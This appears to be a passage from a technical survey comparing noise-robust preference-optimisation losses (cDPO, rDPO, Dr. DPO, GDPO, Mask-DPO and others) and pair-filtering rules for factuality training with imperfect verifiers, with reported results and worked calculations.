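Chowdhury and colleagues first trained GPT-2 large, an older OpenAI model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The model wrote four reviews for each opening, which made six pairs. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and they kept only pairs whose rewards differed by more than 0.1. They then flipped 40% of the labels in 10,000 training pairs. The table shows the average reward after 1,000 steps, where a perfectly positive review scores close to 1.

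| Training | Average reward |
|---|---|
| DPO, clean labels | 0.99 |
| DPO, 40% flipped | 0.88 |
| cDPO, 40% flipped | 0.83 |
| rDPO, 40% flipped | 0.99 |

This is close to an ideal case for rDPO. The experimenters flipped labels at random, at a rate they had set, and every pair had a clear true order. The feature that matters, positive tone, is also the same for every film, whereas the facts in biographies vary from person to person.

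Their second test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, pairs of chatbot replies ranked by people, without added noise. They tried rDPO at four assumed flip rates ($\epsilon$), found that 0.1 worked best, and used the same value for cDPO. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved on the starting model's win rate by 51.2%, DPO by 45.8% and cDPO by 39.2%. Choosing $\epsilon$ based on rDPO's results gave rDPO some advantage over cDPO, but that cannot explain its lead over DPO.

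Smoothing did help in one comparison. Chowdhury and colleagues used the noisy film reviews to train a separate reward model, then trained the language model on its scores by reinforcement learning. The average reward was 0.78 without correction, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with debiasing. Smoothing can therefore help against flipped labels, and its poor results come from using it inside DPO.

### Why smoothing helps so little

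Flipped labels already smooth the data. If a fifth of otherwise similar pairs are reversed, plain DPO stops at $\sigma(h) = 0.8$ on average, the point where smoothing with $\epsilon = 0.2$ would stop on clean labels. Applying cDPO to the noisy labels smooths them a second time, and the balance moves to

$$\sigma(h) = (1-\epsilon)^2 + \epsilon^2 = 0.68.$$

The margin falls from 1.39 to 0.75. The next table uses the earlier example of two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with $\beta = 0.5$.

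| Flip rate | Chance of the better response, DPO | Chance of the better response, cDPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 95% |
| 20% | 94% | 82% |
| 30% | 84% | 66% |
| 40% | 69% | 54% |

In this example, cDPO always ranks the two responses correctly, as DPO does, because smoothing shrinks the margin without changing its sign. The difference between the losses therefore shows up in the text the model generates, but not in a test that measures only which response it prefers.

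Suppose the worse response repeats a common misconception, and the reference model is five times as likely to produce it as the better one. At a flip rate of 20%, plain DPO multiplies the odds of the better response by 16, making it the more likely one. cDPO multiplies them by only 4.5, so a model that always gives its most probable answer would still repeat the misconception. A smaller $\beta$ would correct this by allowing a larger change in the odds, so some of cDPO's poor results may reflect a $\beta$ chosen for plain DPO.

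Smoothing can still prevent overconfidence when a model has begun to memorise its training pairs, because it stops each margin from growing without limit. Overconfidence is a different problem from learning the wrong order for a pair.

### Reweighting without a flip rate

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, avoid choosing $\epsilon$ altogether. Their loss, Dr. DPO, is

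$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \sigma(h_i)^{1/\beta'}\right),$$

where $N$ is the number of pairs and $\beta'$ is a new constant, separate from DPO's $\beta$. The gradient multiplies each pair's usual weight $\sigma(-h)$ by $\sigma(h)^{1/\beta'}$, divided by the average of that quantity over all pairs. Pairs that the model ranks against their labels therefore count for less.

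In an example from Wu and colleagues, two pairs have DPO losses of 0.1 and 1.0. With $\beta' = 0.1$, the multipliers are about 2 and 0, so the second pair has almost no effect on training. With $\beta' = 1$, the value they recommend, the multipliers are 1.4 and 0.6. A very large $\beta'$ gives plain DPO.

Wu and colleagues' formula gives less weight to the examples with the highest loss, which makes it closer to older methods that ignore outliers than to distributionally robust optimisation. They describe it as optimising against the worst case, in the tradition of distributionally robust optimisation, which trains a model to do well even if the data come from a somewhat different distribution. That approach normally gives more weight to the examples with the highest loss.

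With $\beta' = 1$ there is a simple reason why the loss resists random flips. Minimising it means maximising the average of $\sigma(h)$. Because $\sigma(h)$ and $\sigma(-h)$ add up to 1, flipping labels at rate $\epsilon$ changes the expected value for a pair from $\sigma(h)$ to

$$\epsilon + (1-2\epsilon)\,\sigma(h).$$

For any flip rate below one half, the same model maximises both expressions. A correct and a flipped pair with margins of equal size both get a gradient weight proportional to $\sigma(h)\,\sigma(-h)$, whereas plain DPO gives the flipped pair 20 times as much weight as the correct one at a margin of 3. *ROPO* (2024) uses the same property in a milder form by adding a multiple of $\sigma(-h)$ to the plain DPO loss.

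How much weight Dr. DPO gives a pair depends on what the model has already learnt. At the start of training every margin is zero, so Dr. DPO treats all pairs alike. It begins to discount a pair only when training on the others has moved the model against that pair's label. If most pairs favour short, cautious biographies, Dr. DPO can treat a correct pair as mislabelled because it favours a longer and more accurate one.

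### The largest comparison

Wu and colleagues compared the losses using the openly available model Pythia-2.8B and the Helpful and Harmless data, which has about 170,000 dialogues. They flipped up to 40% of the training labels. Preference accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the model's implicit reward, which is used to compute the margin, is higher for the reply that people preferred. The win rate is how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's reply over the dataset's preferred reply.

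| Loss | Accuracy, no added flips | Accuracy, 20% flipped | Accuracy, 40% flipped | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 61.3 | 55.2 | 54.4 | 49.0 |
| cDPO | 63.5 | 61.5 | 55.3 | 51.5 | 45.7 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.5 | 57.1 | 52.2 | 53.5 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 56.7 | 61.7 |

cDPO's accuracy is within 0.2 points of DPO's throughout, but its win rate is about three points lower with and without added label flips. This pattern is expected from a loss that shrinks margins but keeps their signs.

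Dr. DPO has the highest accuracy in every column, but much of its lead exists before any noise is added. It is 2.6 points above DPO with no added flips and 3.6 points above with 40 per cent of labels flipped. Those flips lower its accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 8.4 for DPO and 7.3 for rDPO. Wu and colleagues attribute the initial lead to errors already present in the human labels, which is plausible, though Dr. DPO could also suit these data for some other reason.

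The win rates are harder to interpret. Dr. DPO's replies won more often after training on 40% flipped labels than on the original ones, and so did rDPO's. More label noise should not improve a model, so either these figures vary considerably between runs or GPT-4's judgments favored some side effect of the noise. The 12.7-point lead over DPO at 40% flips is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. The order was the same in a separate comparison with the larger Llama-2-13B, where the win rates were 63.7% for Dr. DPO, 60.5% for rDPO, 59.1% for DPO and 53.5% for cDPO.

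### Soft labels

The losses so far receive only the order of each pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) adds a soft label $\hat p$ between 0.5 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the first response is really better. Its loss, GDPO, replaces the probability of each response with a weighted geometric average of the two, which simplifies to

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GDPO}} = -\log\sigma\big((2\hat p - 1)\,h\big).$$

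A pair with $\hat p = 0.5$ has no effect, and one with $\hat p = 1$ gives the ordinary DPO loss. cDPO can also use $\hat p$ by setting $1-\epsilon$ to each pair's $\hat p$. At the start of training, the two losses have identical gradients because both give a pair a weight of $\hat p - 0.5$. The gradients diverge as the margin grows, as the weights at a margin of 2 show.

| Soft label $\hat p$ | cDPO | GDPO |
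|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.33 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.07 | 0.13 |

For a nearly even pair, cDPO strongly pushes the model back towards balance between the two responses, while GDPO barely updates the model. If a verifier cannot tell which of two biographies is better, there is little reason to train the model to make them equally likely.

The researchers trained PaLM 2-XS, a small Google model, on summaries, dialogue and everyday plans such as going to see a film. To produce the soft labels, they showed each pair of answers to the larger PaLM 2-L in both orders and averaged the probabilities it gave to each answer. For DPO, they rounded these labels to record only which answer was preferred. The table shows how often each trained model's output beat one written by PaLM 2-L.

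| Training data | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4 | 75.0 | 77.7 |
| Plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Plans, without labels of 0.8 or above | 84.8 | 68.6 | 86.9 |
| Plans, mostly low-confidence labels | 82.8 | 73.2 | 84.3 |

cDPO did worse than DPO in every row but the first. Its largest deficit, 16 points, came when the confident labels had been removed, because its target margins are then all small. GDPO beat DPO by about two points in each case. ROPO, also in the comparison, did about as well as plain DPO.

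To test judging separately from writing, the researchers checked which of two plans each trained model's implicit reward scored higher. Some of the plans came from models that had not supplied training data. DPO's accuracy fell from 94% on familiar kinds of pairs to between 62% and 66% on the new ones. cDPO had the best average accuracy but still wrote worse plans. The paper calls this an objective mismatch because cDPO estimates preference probabilities well, but when a model writes its single most probable answer, that answer also depends on what was common in the original data.

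These results concern ambiguous pairs more than pairs with flipped labels, since the experiments added no wrong labels. PaLM 2-L also labelled the training pairs, wrote one response in each, supplied the outputs that the trained models were compared against and, in an instruction-tuned version, judged the results. Any systematic error in its preference judgements would therefore have raised the scores of the models that learnt it. Comparisons against GPT-4 outputs ranked the models in the same order on the three planning datasets, but used the same judge.

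### Flips that depend on the score gap

For factuality pairs, the main difficulty is assuming that every pair has the same flip rate. Verifier errors are more likely to reverse a pair when its scores are close. In the earlier worked example, with 16 and 14 true claims out of 20 and the error rates from the VeriScore audit, 18.5% of untied pairs are flipped. The next table groups the untied pairs by observed gap. The last column shows how far rDPO's average push, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.185 for every pair, differs from the push that clean labels would give.

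| Observed gap | Share of untied pairs | Flipped | Excess push from rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 claim | 32% | 32% | −0.21 |
| 2 or 3 claims | 47% | 15% | +0.05 |
| 4 claims or more | 21% | 5% | +0.22 |

If the true flip rate in a group is $e$ and the loss assumes $\epsilon$, the excess is

$$\frac{\epsilon - e}{1-2\epsilon}.$$

The errors cancel over the whole set, so the loss is unbiased overall but wrong for every group. If the model can distinguish the groups, rDPO corrects too little for the close pairs and keeps widening the margin on the clear pairs without limit.

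GDPO looks better suited to this pattern, because $\hat p$ can vary with the gap. In the example, the soft labels would be 0.68, 0.85 and 0.95, and the multipliers $2\hat p - 1$ would be 0.36, 0.70 and 0.91. These values do not transfer to other pipelines, because they depend on the number of claims and the method for choosing pairs.

### When the errors share a cause

The robust losses become inaccurate when the flip rate varies with the gap, and harmful when it exceeds 50% in some recognisable group. In the earlier example, one pair in ten has a truer response that paraphrases heavily, and the verifier flips 71% of those pairs and 10% of the rest, or 16% overall. The table gives the margin at which the average push falls to zero in each group if the model learns a separate margin for each, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.16 in cDPO and rDPO and $\beta'$ set to 1 in Dr. DPO. Positive margins favour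 the truer response.

| Loss | Ordinary pairs | Heavily paraphrased pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2.20 | −0.90 |
| cDPO | 1.22 | −0.59 |
| rDPO | no limit | −1.45 |
| Dr. DPO | no limit | no limit in the wrong direction |

When the verifier is biased, the losses rank in the opposite order from their ranking under random flips. Those that recover best from random flips learn the bias most thoroughly, because they treat the majority label in each group as the truth. cDPO does the least damage only because it learns the least. This agrees with the work on feature-dependent noise that Gupta and Joshi mention. The calculation leaves out what a real model shares between groups, which could limit the bias or spread it.

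*When Human Preferences Flip* tries to handle such patterns by estimating the probability that each pair's label was flipped. It assumes that annotators first make a judgement that follows their true intention, and that the label may then be flipped. If the estimated probabilities are accurate, the method should learn what it would have learnt from clean labels.

In exact-likelihood form, such a loss replaces the constant $\epsilon$ with $\epsilon_i$:

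$$-\log\big[(1-\epsilon_i)\,\sigma(h_i) + \epsilon_i\,\sigma(-h_i)\big].$$

With a reliable $\epsilon_i$, this could learn the right order even from a group in which 71% of labels are flipped. But the labels alone are not enough to estimate $\epsilon_i$. If heavily paraphrased responses lose 71% of the time, the verifier may be biased against them, or they may really be less factual in 71% of pairs. Both explanations would produce the same training data. Telling them apart requires either an assumption about which features cause errors or a set of independently checked pairs.

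*RE-PO* likewise does not assume that every recorded preference is equally reliable. Another approach, meta-reweighting, uses a small trusted set to learn how much weight to give each pair. The algorithm takes a trial step on the noisy pairs, measures the effect on the trusted pairs, and reduces the weight of the noisy pairs that made the result worse. This could detect a bias against paraphrase if the trusted set contains enough paraphrased responses and its labels do not come from the same verifier.

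### Estimating the flip rate from an audit

Users of cDPO or rDPO have to choose a flip probability, which can be between 0 and 0.5 according to the *TRL documentation* for Hugging Face's widely used training library. Chowdhury and colleagues recommend choosing it by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing the results on pairs held back from training. If the same verifier labelled those pairs, they contain the same systematic errors, and the value that scores best may be the one that most closely reproduces the verifier's bias.

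An audit of single claims gives only a rough estimate of the flip rate. For one pair of responses, the flip rates calculated earlier ranged from 18.5% to 36%, depending on which measured error rates were used.

With rDPO, overestimating the flip rate is riskier than underestimating it. Suppose the true rate is 20%. If the loss assumes 10%, the average margin settles at 1.95, which is still better than plain DPO's 1.39. If it assumes 30%, a push of at least 0.25 remains however large the margin becomes, which is half the strength of DPO's push at the start of training. DPO can widen a margin by making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster, so an endless push could make the truer answer less likely too. When the evidence gives only a range for the flip rate, a value near the bottom is safer.

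Auditing pairs directly would avoid most of the assumptions. People would check the claims in both responses and compare the resulting order with the recorded one. At the $4 per biography that Min and colleagues paid, 200 pairs would cost about $1,600. If 20% of those pairs were flipped, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 14% to 26%. Similar precision in each of three score-gap bands would require 600 pairs.

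Human errors would then push the estimate in the riskier direction. If the verifier flips 15% of pairs and the human check independently gets 10% of the orders wrong, they will disagree on

$$0.15 \times 0.90 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 22\%$$

of pairs. Treating every disagreement as a verifier error would make rDPO push too hard. A second check of the disagreements would remove some of this bias, and it would also show whether the flipped pairs have something in common, which a single value of $\epsilon$ cannot express.

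### Losses built for factuality

None of the tests above used pairs ranked by a claim-by-claim verifier, and there seems to be no published test of cDPO, rDPO, Dr. DPO or GDPO that did. Two other losses, F-DPO and Mask-DPO, were designed for factuality. Both use factuality labels to address errors in the original preferences or in whole-response training, but they don't address errors in those labels.

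F-DPO starts from existing preference pairs and a binary judgement of whether each response is factual. If the chosen response is labelled non-factual and the rejected one is labelled factual, F-DPO swaps them. It also adds a margin to the loss, so that training separates the responses further when their factuality labels differ.

Swapping reduces the share of wrongly ordered pairs only if the judge is accurate enough. Suppose exactly one response in each pair is factual, and the judge wrongly rejects 20% of factual responses and wrongly accepts 30% of non-factual ones, with independent errors. It will then swap 56% of the pairs that need it and 6% of the pairs already in the right order. If 30% of the pairs were in the wrong order before the swap, about 17% will be afterwards. If both error rates were 50%, the judge's labels would carry no information and the share of pairs in the wrong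 order would rise to 40%.

The margin makes each remaining mistake more harmful. If it enters the loss in the usual way, as $-\log\sigma(h-m)$, a flipped pair with $m = 1$ starts with a weight of 0.73 instead of 0.5. Pairs whose labels differ get this extra weight, and they include every pair that the judge has wrongly swapped.

Binary labels also suit short answers better than biographies. The verifier accepted 87% of true claims in the audit. At that rate, if a response counts as factual only when the verifier accepts every claim, a biography of 20 true claims would pass just 6% of the time. Most pairs would then have two "not factual" labels, and the method would leave their order unchanged.

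Mask-DPO computes its loss only on the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one. With accurate labels, it would not promote the outdated net worth in the chosen Ambani biography or suppress his father's correct name in the rejected one.

The table shows how much this helps when labels are inaccurate. It assumes that each sentence makes one claim, and that 16 of 20 sentences are true in the chosen response and 14 of 20 in the rejected one.

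| Method and verifier | True, among sentences made more probable | False, among sentences made less probable |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 80% | 30% |
| Mask-DPO, audit rates for general questions | 97% | 75% |
| Mask-DPO, audit rates for biographies | 99% | 57% |
| Mask-DPO, half of false claims accepted | 87% | 62% |

Even with a poor verifier, the loss gives a cleaner signal than plain DPO. A flipped pair also does less harm, because the loss still skips the sentences labelled false in the chosen response. The weak point is the rejected response, where, at the audit's rates for biographies, 43% of the sentences that training makes less probable are true. These true sentences are likely to be obscure facts for which a search finds no support.

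Mask-DPO also loses a protection that comes from comparing whole responses. If the verifier wrongly rejects a birthplace that both biographies give, their ranking does not change. Plain DPO then raises the probability of that sentence in the chosen response and lowers it in the rejected one, and the two effects largely cancel. Mask-DPO skips the sentence in the chosen response but still lowers its probability in the rejected one, so the model learns to avoid a true statement.

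## Minimum score gaps and other filters on pairs

A robust loss keeps every pair and is designed to limit the harm from wrong labels. Another option is to drop pairs whose order looks doubtful and train on the rest with plain DPO. The usual filter is a minimum score gap, sometimes combined with limits on length or a requirement that two verifiers agree.

### Every unequal pair, or only the widest

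Tian and colleagues required only that the two scores in a pair differ, so their biographies gave at most 13,320 pairs. They sampled six answers to each of 900 medical questions, which gave at most 13,500 pairs. Training Llama-2 7B on these pairs raised the share of correct claims, by their automated count, from 70% to 90% on biographies and from 64% to 78% on medical questions. Many of the pairs must have had close scores, so large measured gains are possible without a minimum gap.

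Using all the pairs also gives some protection against small errors. If ten answers have ten different scores, the answer ranked $k$-th is the chosen response in $10-k$ pairs and the rejected one in $k-1$. Every pair has the same weight at the start of training, so the total push on that answer is proportional to

$$(10-k)-(k-1) = 11-2k.$$

The best answer gets 9, the second 7, the third 5 and the worst −9. A verifier error that swaps the second and third answers flips one of the 45 pairs, and training still pushes both answers strongly upwards. A large error does more damage. Ranking the worst answer first, for example, flips all nine of its pairs.

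Tian and colleagues also found that a cruder score can produce better pairs. In a version of their method that uses no outside source, the model answers a question about each claim many times, and the method scores the claim by how consistent the answers are. They used either simple word matching or GPT-3.5 to decide which answers meant the same thing. With one scoring method, 84.0% of the claims in the trained model's biographies were correct when they used word matching, compared with 79.4% when they used GPT-3.5. Word matching also did better in their three other comparisons, though by only half a point in one. They suspect that word matching errs consistently in one direction, while GPT-3.5 errs in both. If so, the result fits the earlier point that uneven errors harm a ranking more than uniform ones.

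Chen and colleagues kept at most one pair per prompt. From ten answers they took the two that differed most in factual precision, provided the difference exceeded 0.1 and the chosen answer's length was within 10% of the rejected one's. If no pair met both conditions, they dropped the prompt. About 4,000 prompts gave 3,700 pairs, or one pair for every eleven verified answers, whereas Tian and colleagues' rule gives up to 4.5 pairs per answer.

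The two conditions together removed fewer than one prompt in ten, so the threshold can have done little to prevent flipped pairs. In the earlier calculation for ten equally precise answers, verifier error alone produced an average widest gap of 0.23, more than twice the 0.1 minimum. Chen and colleagues say they use the threshold because DPO needs enough variation in precision to learn from. They report results for only this one value, and their ablations vary the reward used in reinforcement learning, so they don't measure what the threshold contributed.

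### Matching length and content

Short and long answers often differ widely in precision. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time about the eight facts it knows best and 60% of the time about the next twelve. An answer that stops after eight facts has an expected precision of 0.90, and one that gives all twenty has 0.72. The gap of 0.18 passes a threshold of 0.1, so training favours the answer with about seven true facts over the one with about fourteen. The label is correct by the definition of factual precision, so more accurate verification would not help. Raising the threshold could worsen the problem if answers of similar length usually have smaller gaps, because it would remove more of those pairs.

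Chen and colleagues added their length condition for this reason. After DPO, their model's answers averaged 25.7 supported claims over six tests, up from 17.5, and precision rose from 55.9% to 67.8%. No comparison run omits the length condition, so its contribution is unknown, but training on these pairs clearly did not reduce the number of supported claims. The answers did get worse in other ways. A GPT-4o judge preferred them to the original Llama model's answers in 37.8% of comparisons, down from 51.0% before DPO.

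Even with length matching, a vague answer can score higher than a detailed one. Suppose two answers have 20 sentences each. The first makes 20 checkable claims, of which 14 are true. The second makes only 10, of which 9 are true, and fills its other sentences with general praise. VeriScore counts only verifiable claims, so the first answer scores 0.70 and the second 0.90. Only a limit on the difference in claim counts would exclude this pair.

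### Building pairs with an unreliable flag

Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, apply such a limit. Their method, VERI-DPO, trains Llama-3.1-8B to write the part of a hospital discharge summary that recounts the patient's stay. The verifier, a medical language model fine-tuned on clinicians' labels, checks each claim against the patient's records and labels it supported, contradicted or not addressed. The paper's name for the contradicted label is "Not Supported", but the label covers only claims that conflict with the records.

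For each prompt, the model writes eight summaries. A summary with $n_A$ supported, $n_B$ contradicted and $n_C$ unaddressed claims, $n$ in total, gets the score

$$U = n_A - 3n_B - 0.5\,n_C + 0.25\min(n, 12) - 2\,d\,n - 2\,m,$$

where $d$ is the fraction of duplicated content and $m$ counts pieces of template-like text. For example, a summary with 17 supported claims and one unaddressed claim scores 19.5 if it has no duplication or template text. One with 13 supported, four contradicted and one unaddressed scores 3.5. A contradiction costs as much as three supported claims earn, so the score rewards detail as well as accuracy.

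Two summaries form a pair only if they meet all of these conditions:

- Their scores differ by at least 2.
- Their claim counts differ by at most six.
- The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled contradicted and at most one high-confidence contradiction flag.
- The rejected summary has at least one such flag.

The verifier flags a claim when its raw score for "contradicted" exceeds its scores for both other labels by more than 0.8, after an adjustment that makes the label harder to assign. The flag is still unreliable. On the development data, where about 8% of claims were contradicted, its precision was about 0.29 and its recall 0.18. In 1,000 claims, the verifier would correctly flag about 14 of the 80 contradictions and wrongly flag about 35 claims that the records do not contradict.

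The flag is hardly more informative about a whole summary. The untrained model's summaries contained about 18 claims each. If the flag had the same error rates on these claims and its errors were independent, a summary with no contradictions would get at least one flag about half the time, and a summary with four contradictions would get at least one about 74% of the time. Requiring the rejected summary to have a flag therefore does little to ensure that it is the worse of the pair.

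The minimum gap of 2 is also lenient, because changing one label from supported to contradicted moves the score by 4. However, the pairs that passed had an average gap of 20.3, so most were probably far above the minimum. Chosen summaries averaged 0.48 claims labelled contradicted, and rejected ones averaged 4.77.

Choosing among eight summaries could produce that difference by chance. Randomly chosen summaries for the same prompts averaged about 2.2 contradicted labels. If all eight summaries for a prompt were equally accurate and the labels varied at random, a Poisson calculation gives averages of about 0.4 for the lowest count and 4.5 for the highest. The size of the gap therefore cannot show that the pairs are correctly ordered. Better evidence is that the trained model improved according to the original verifier, a second judge and human readers.

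The 72 training patients supplied 2,160 prompts, of which 1,513 gave a pair. The rules removed 30% of the prompts, far more than Chen and colleagues' conditions did.

### Testing the rules separately

Liu and colleagues trained models on four versions of the pairs, with three random seeds for each. All four versions used the same 1,513 prompts and the same pool of summaries. One took two summaries at random and put them in random order. Another dropped the limits on contradictions and flags. A third dropped the coverage rules, meaning the claim-count limit and the parts of the score that concern length, repetition and template text. It ranked summaries by

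$$\frac{n_A - 3n_B - 0.5\,n_C}{n}$$

and required a gap of 0.15 on that scale. The results below come from 120 test prompts. The second column gives the average difference in contradicted labels between the rejected and the chosen summary in the training pairs.

| Training pairs | Extra contradicted labels in rejected summary | Contradicted claims, own verifier | Contradicted claims, GPT-4o | Supported claims per summary, GPT-4o |
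|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 10.7% | 11.6% | 12.0 |
| Random pairs | 0.08 | 10.3% | 10.2% | 11.6 |
| All rules | 4.28 | 1.3% | 7.4% | 13.1 |
| No contradiction or flag limits | 4.30 | 2.0% | 7.1% | 13.9 |
| No coverage rules | 4.75 | 1.6% | 8.6% | 12.4 |

Random pairs brought almost no improvement, so the gains depended on the verifier's ranking and not just on running DPO on the model's own summaries. The ranking was useful even though most of the verifier's individual flags were wrong.

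Dropping the coverage rules gave pairs with the largest difference in contradicted labels, but training on them produced a worse model. GPT-4o found more contradictions and fewer supported claims in its output. Averaged by patient, the contradiction rate was 1.6 percentage points lower for the model trained with the full set of rules (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 2.8). The difference was only 0.2 points when measured with the verifier that built the pairs, so an evaluation with that verifier alone would have missed most of the problem.

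One reason may be that the simpler score favours fewer claims. Without the coverage rules, chosen summaries averaged 1.6 fewer claims than rejected ones. The score also rewards repetition. A summary with ten supported and two contradicted claims scores 0.33, and repeating five of the supported claims raises this to 0.53. The trained model's duplication rate was 0.090, compared with 0.018 under the full rules. Random pairs gave a similar rate of 0.084, so the simpler score probably left existing repetition in place rather than creating it.

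Dropping the limits on contradictions and flags had little effect. GPT-4o found slightly fewer contradictions without them, but the difference was not statistically significant. Because 82% of the pairs contained the same two summaries as under the full rules, the experiment provides little evidence about how a stricter or more accurate flag would perform.

The ablation does not show whether filtering is better than keeping everything. None of the four versions kept every pair with unequal scores, which is what Tian and colleagues did, and all four used only prompts that had passed the full set of rules. The version without coverage rules changed the score, the minimum gap and the claim-count limit together, so their separate effects are unknown.

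### Keeping pairs on which two metrics agree

A gap threshold relies on one verifier's scores, so it cannot filter out pairs in which that verifier mistakenly scores the less factual response much higher. A second verifier can sometimes catch these errors. Godbole and Jia found that two verifiers with similar accuracy often flagged different claims, which suggests that many of their mistakes differ too.

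*Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) tested this idea on one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts. Each summary was scored with two metrics that need little compute. SBERTScore measures how similar the summary is in meaning to the source, and SummaC estimates whether the source implies the summary. The paper kept a pair only if the same summary scored higher on both metrics, which removed between 27% and 37% of pairs, depending on the model and dataset.

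The disagreement rate alone does not determine how many of the remaining labels are wrong. Suppose the two metrics disagree on 30% of pairs. If they are equally accurate and make independent errors, each ranks about 82% of pairs correctly, and about 5% of the pairs they agree on are flipped. If each is instead wrong on 25% of pairs, and both are wrong on 10%, about 14% of the agreed pairs are flipped.

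Ye and colleagues trained four models with DPO. One summary in each pair was the model's best from beam search, which follows several promising texts at once. The other was either the second-best summary from the same search or a greedy summary, made by always taking the most probable next token. They report results on AlignScore, an automatic measure of consistency with the source, where higher is better.

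| Data and model | Runner-up pairs, no filter | Runner-up pairs, filter | Greedy pairs, no filter | Greedy pairs, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News, BART | 78.5 | 86.6 | 79.9 | 86.1 |
| News, GPT-J | 71.7 | 70.9 | 70.0 | 75.8 |
| News, Llama 3.2 | 87.5 | 88.7 | 86.3 | 87.1 |
| News, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 82.8 | 83.0 | 83.1 | 83.2 |
| Reddit, BART | 94.7 | 94.1 | 94.4 | 94.2 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 95.6 | 93.7 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
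| Reddit, Llama 3.2 | 91.8 | 93.5 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 89.2 | 90.9 | 89.3 | 89.9 |

The results for the filter are mixed, although Ye and colleagues write that it "further enhanced performance". It raised the score in 11 of the 16 comparisons and lowered it in the other five. GPT-J did worse with the filter in three of four settings, and BART did worse in both Reddit settings. The median change was a gain of 0.7 points. Three gains of 5.8 to 8.1 points, all on news articles, account for most of the average improvement. The paper reports no repeated runs for these settings, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

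Filtered pairs compare more favourably with a single metric, giving a better model than either metric alone in 15 of the 16 settings. Combining two weak metrics therefore seems worthwhile, but it is less clear whether to discard the pairs on which the metrics disagree.

The way the unfiltered runs handled disputed pairs may explain why. Ye and colleagues suggest that contradictory labels could appear in different training batches, which implies that a disputed pair could enter the data once in each order. The DPO loss for the two copies together is lowest when the margin is zero. Training would then keep the model near its starting preference on disputed pairs, which may often have nearly the same effect as leaving them out. A pipeline that settled each dispute by trusting one metric could gain more from the filter.

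Requiring two verifiers to agree can't remove errors they share, such as those caused by a misleading search result that both use. Using different sources of evidence would probably help more than using two language models with the same search results.

### When wider gaps give worse training

Ye and colleagues also compared types of pairs with very different average score gaps. They trained BART on news summaries again, this time adding pairs in which the second summary came from random sampling. The best beam-search summaries had an average AlignScore of 61.9 before training. The last column gives results for a rule from Choi and colleagues (2024), which always prefers the beam-search summary without scoring either summary. For runner-up pairs, the rule prefers the search's first choice.

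| Second summary | Similarity to the first | Its average AlignScore | After training, filtered labels | After training, fixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.94 | 61.5 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| Greedy | 0.83 | 58.9 | 86.1 | 36.3 |
| Random sample | 0.35 | 19.2 | 72.0 | 66.4 |

With filtered labels, random samples gave by far the widest average gap and the smallest improvement. Ye and colleagues think these pairs were too easy. If a rejected summary is obviously bad, a model can learn to avoid it without learning to check a name or a date. In a close pair, the factual error may be one of the few differences. However, the summaries' similarity changed along with the gap, so either could explain the result.

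The fixed rule, which always prefers the beam search summary, shows that poor labels on close pairs can harm training. Beam search beats greedy decoding by three points on average, but its summary is often the worse of the two. Training on these labels cut the score from 61.9 to 36.3, while better labels for the same kind of pair raised it to 86.1. The fixed rule helped substantially only when beam search was paired with random samples, which are nearly always worse. Wide gaps are therefore safer when the verifier is poor, but the model may learn less from them when the verifier is good.

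In *COIG-P*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested gap thresholds directly on general preference data. They collected Chinese questions, gathered answers from 15 language models and had eight of those models score the answers. For 1,000 questions, they formed all possible pairs, removed those below a chosen score gap, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the rest. Performance on a Chinese test of general answer quality tended to rise until the threshold reached 2.0 and declined beyond it, so they used 2.0 for the full dataset. Two people checked 240 of the resulting pairs and judged the chosen answer both correct and better than the rejected one in 91% of them.

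The decline at high thresholds has at least two possible causes. The sweep did not hold the number of pairs constant, so a stricter threshold left less training data. Gao and colleagues' strictest confidence threshold also left too little data. The pairs that remained at stricter thresholds were also easier, and perhaps more of them combined a strong model's answer with a weak model's.

The best gap threshold in *COIG-P* cannot be transferred to factual precision, because its scores measure general quality on a different scale. No paper on the factuality pipelines discussed here reports a comparison of gap thresholds with everything else fixed. The minimum gaps of 0.1 in Chen and colleagues' pipeline and 2 in VERI-DPO worked within larger designs, but there is no direct evidence that they are the best settings.

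### Which prompts and answers remain

A gap threshold removes prompts on which all the sampled answers score about the same. Some of these prompts need no training because the answers are all accurate. On others, every answer repeats the same false claim. If all ten biographies of a person give the same wrong birthplace, for example, the filter may remove that person from the data altogether. DPO on the model's own answers could not have taught it the right birthplace anyway, because none of them contains it. But if at least one biography had left the birthplace out, DPO could have taught the model to do the same, and the filter may remove that prompt too.

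Filters that depend on a classifier introduce that classifier's mistakes. Chen and colleagues first asked a language model to pick out fact-seeking questions from real conversations, but the selection was so noisy that they generated new questions instead. Lin and colleagues (2024) report in *FLAME*, an earlier method for factuality training, that an inaccurate sentence classifier made training worse.

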